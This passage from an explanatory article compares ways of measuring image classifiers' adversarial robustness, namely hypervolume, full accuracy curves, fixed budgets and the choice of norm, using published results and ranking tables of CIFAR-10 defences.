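The measure still requires a choice of maximum budget, because the area needs an upper limit. For L∞, Guo and colleagues divide the range up to 8/255 into ten steps. They also find large reversals in ranking. A network by Sehwag and colleagues has a lower robust accuracy than one by Wang and colleagues (60.27% against 72.35%) but a higher hypervolume (0.7502 against 0.7019). Guo and colleagues suggest that some stronger defences are less confident, perhaps because they do well mainly on easy images or make cautious predictions on all of them.

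Hypervolume therefore mixes distortion with confidence, and confidence can change without any boundary moving. Suppose two classes share nearly all the probability and their logits differ by 1. The probabilities are then 73% and 27%. Doubling every logit makes them 88% and 12%, but every image keeps its label and its minimal distortion. The score can also stay well above zero after an attack succeeds. If the correct label has a probability of 0.4 and a wrong one has 0.6, the image is misclassified but still scores 0.60. (Guo and colleagues also describe a version that uses the gap between the correct label's probability and the next highest, which does reach zero at the boundary.)

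Guo and colleagues recommend hypervolume partly for comparing weak defences, whose robust accuracies are all close to zero. The values need care, however, because one of their tables gives an L2 score of 0.2127 and another gives 0.0009 for what appears to be the same undefended network.

### The whole curve

A published curve lets readers apply their own budget, compute any other summary over inputs and see whether one defence dominates another. Risse and colleagues recommend curves as the standard tool for these reasons. They examined 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results at only one budget, five at a handful of budgets, and five across a wide range.

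Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020) make the same recommendation in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, after testing 16 defences with 15 attacks. They plot accuracy against the budget, and then against the number of attack steps or queries at a fixed budget. If one defence falls to zero accuracy after 10 steps and another after 100, the first set of curves may show no difference between them. The second set shows that one takes ten times as many steps to break as the other, which matters when a service limits how often anyone can query it.

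Even a full curve covers only one kind of attacker. Dong and colleagues found that a randomised ensemble kept 79.7% accuracy at 8/255 against NES, an attack that uses only the network's output scores, while an adversarially trained network kept 65.5%. Against an attack that used the networks' gradients, the order reversed, and the ensemble kept 23.5% while the adversarially trained network kept 48.3%.

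Curves take more computation than robust accuracy at one budget, and they don't rank two defences whose curves cross. This is a serious drawback for a leaderboard of 98 defences, but a buyer choosing between two can look at where the curves cross and decide whether the budgets below or above that point matter more.

### When a fixed budget makes sense

A fixed budget is the better choice when something outside the evaluation limits the attacker. Suppose a person checks every image before a classifier processes it, and tests show that the person notices L2 changes above 0.5. C8's advantage at larger budgets then doesn't matter, and a buyer who ranked the defences by an area that includes it would choose the wrong one.

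Large changes can also alter what the image shows. If a change turns a picture of one digit into another, a classifier that changes its answer has made no error. Both the area and the far end of the curve can include such changes, and so count correct answers as errors.

Risse and colleagues estimate where this conflict must begin by measuring the distance between the closest pair of images from different classes. In L∞, this distance is 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. The conflict actually starts at half that distance, because the midpoint is then within the budget of both images and no classifier can give it both labels. For CIFAR-10, half the distance is about 0.135, more than four times the standard budget of 8/255 (0.031). For the traffic signs it is about 0.035, so 8/255 is close to the limit.

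In one crossing reported by Dong and colleagues, TRADES, a form of adversarial training, has higher accuracy than standard adversarial training under L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.05 but lower accuracy at 0.15. The larger budget is nearly five times the standard one and beyond the 0.135 at which the closest pair of images conflicts, so a user worried about barely visible changes can ignore that crossing. The crossings in Risse and colleagues' experiment occur at much smaller budgets, between 1/255 and 8/255.

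The distance between the closest pair is only a rough guide, because it depends on one unusual pair and people may notice a change long before it turns an image into something else. Göpfert and colleagues point out that whether a person notices a change depends on the image it is applied to, so no norm can match human perception exactly. A change that is invisible on a photograph of gravel may be obvious at the same size on one of a clear sky.

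Arguing for a fixed budget also requires a reason for the particular number, but Risse and colleagues found no stated reasons for the budgets that had become standard. Developers can also target a standard budget with a training method that moves the boundary just past it on many images. This raises the reported accuracy but does little to protect against slightly larger changes. Risse and colleagues saw possible signs of this on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, where the slope of the curve changed near the budget used in training.

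One compromise is to measure the area only up to the largest budget that matters, which is the same as counting every larger distance as equal to that limit. With a limit of 1.0, P's mean distance is 0.6 and Q's is 0.72, so Q ranks first. P overtakes Q only when the limit exceeds 1.6. The evaluator still has to choose the limit, but a small change in it changes the score only slightly, whereas a small change in a single budget near 0.5 can move P's robust accuracy from 100% to 20%.

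### Rankings under different norms

All of these methods still require a choice of norm. The table gives the DOI ranks of seven of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences that Scionis and colleagues tested. C10 and C11 use the same architecture and both come from a paper by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli. C6 is by Gowal and colleagues, C12 by Rebuffi and colleagues, and C16 by Zhong and colleagues.

| Defence | Norm used in training | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
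|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | L∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | **1** |
| C8 | L1 | 3 | **1** | 3 | 16 |
| C9 | L1, L2 and L∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| C10 | L∞ | 19 | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| C11 | L2 | 5 | 2 | **1** | 12 |
| C12 | L∞ | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| C16 | L0 | **1** | 18 | 18 | 18 |

A different defence ranks first under each norm, though C8 and C11 both do well under L1 and L2. The defence that ranks first under L∞ is in the bottom half under the other three. C12 ranks between sixth and eighth under every norm, which may suit a defender who doesn't know what kind of change to expect. Training C9 against several norms helped less than one would expect from its design, since it ranks only 15th under L∞.

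Changing the norm can also create or remove a crossing. Suppose a linear classifier F has L2 distances of 1 and 4, and another, G, has 2 and 3, so that their curves cross. Switching to L∞ multiplies all of a linear classifier's distances by the same factor. If that factor is 0.5 for F and 0.1 for G, F's distances become 0.5 and 2 and G's become 0.2 and 0.3, so F now dominates.

The ImageNet rankings depend less on the norm. Three defences by Singh, Croce and Hein rank in the top four of ten under every norm. But all ten were trained against L∞ changes, so we can't tell from them how a defence designed for another norm would rank.
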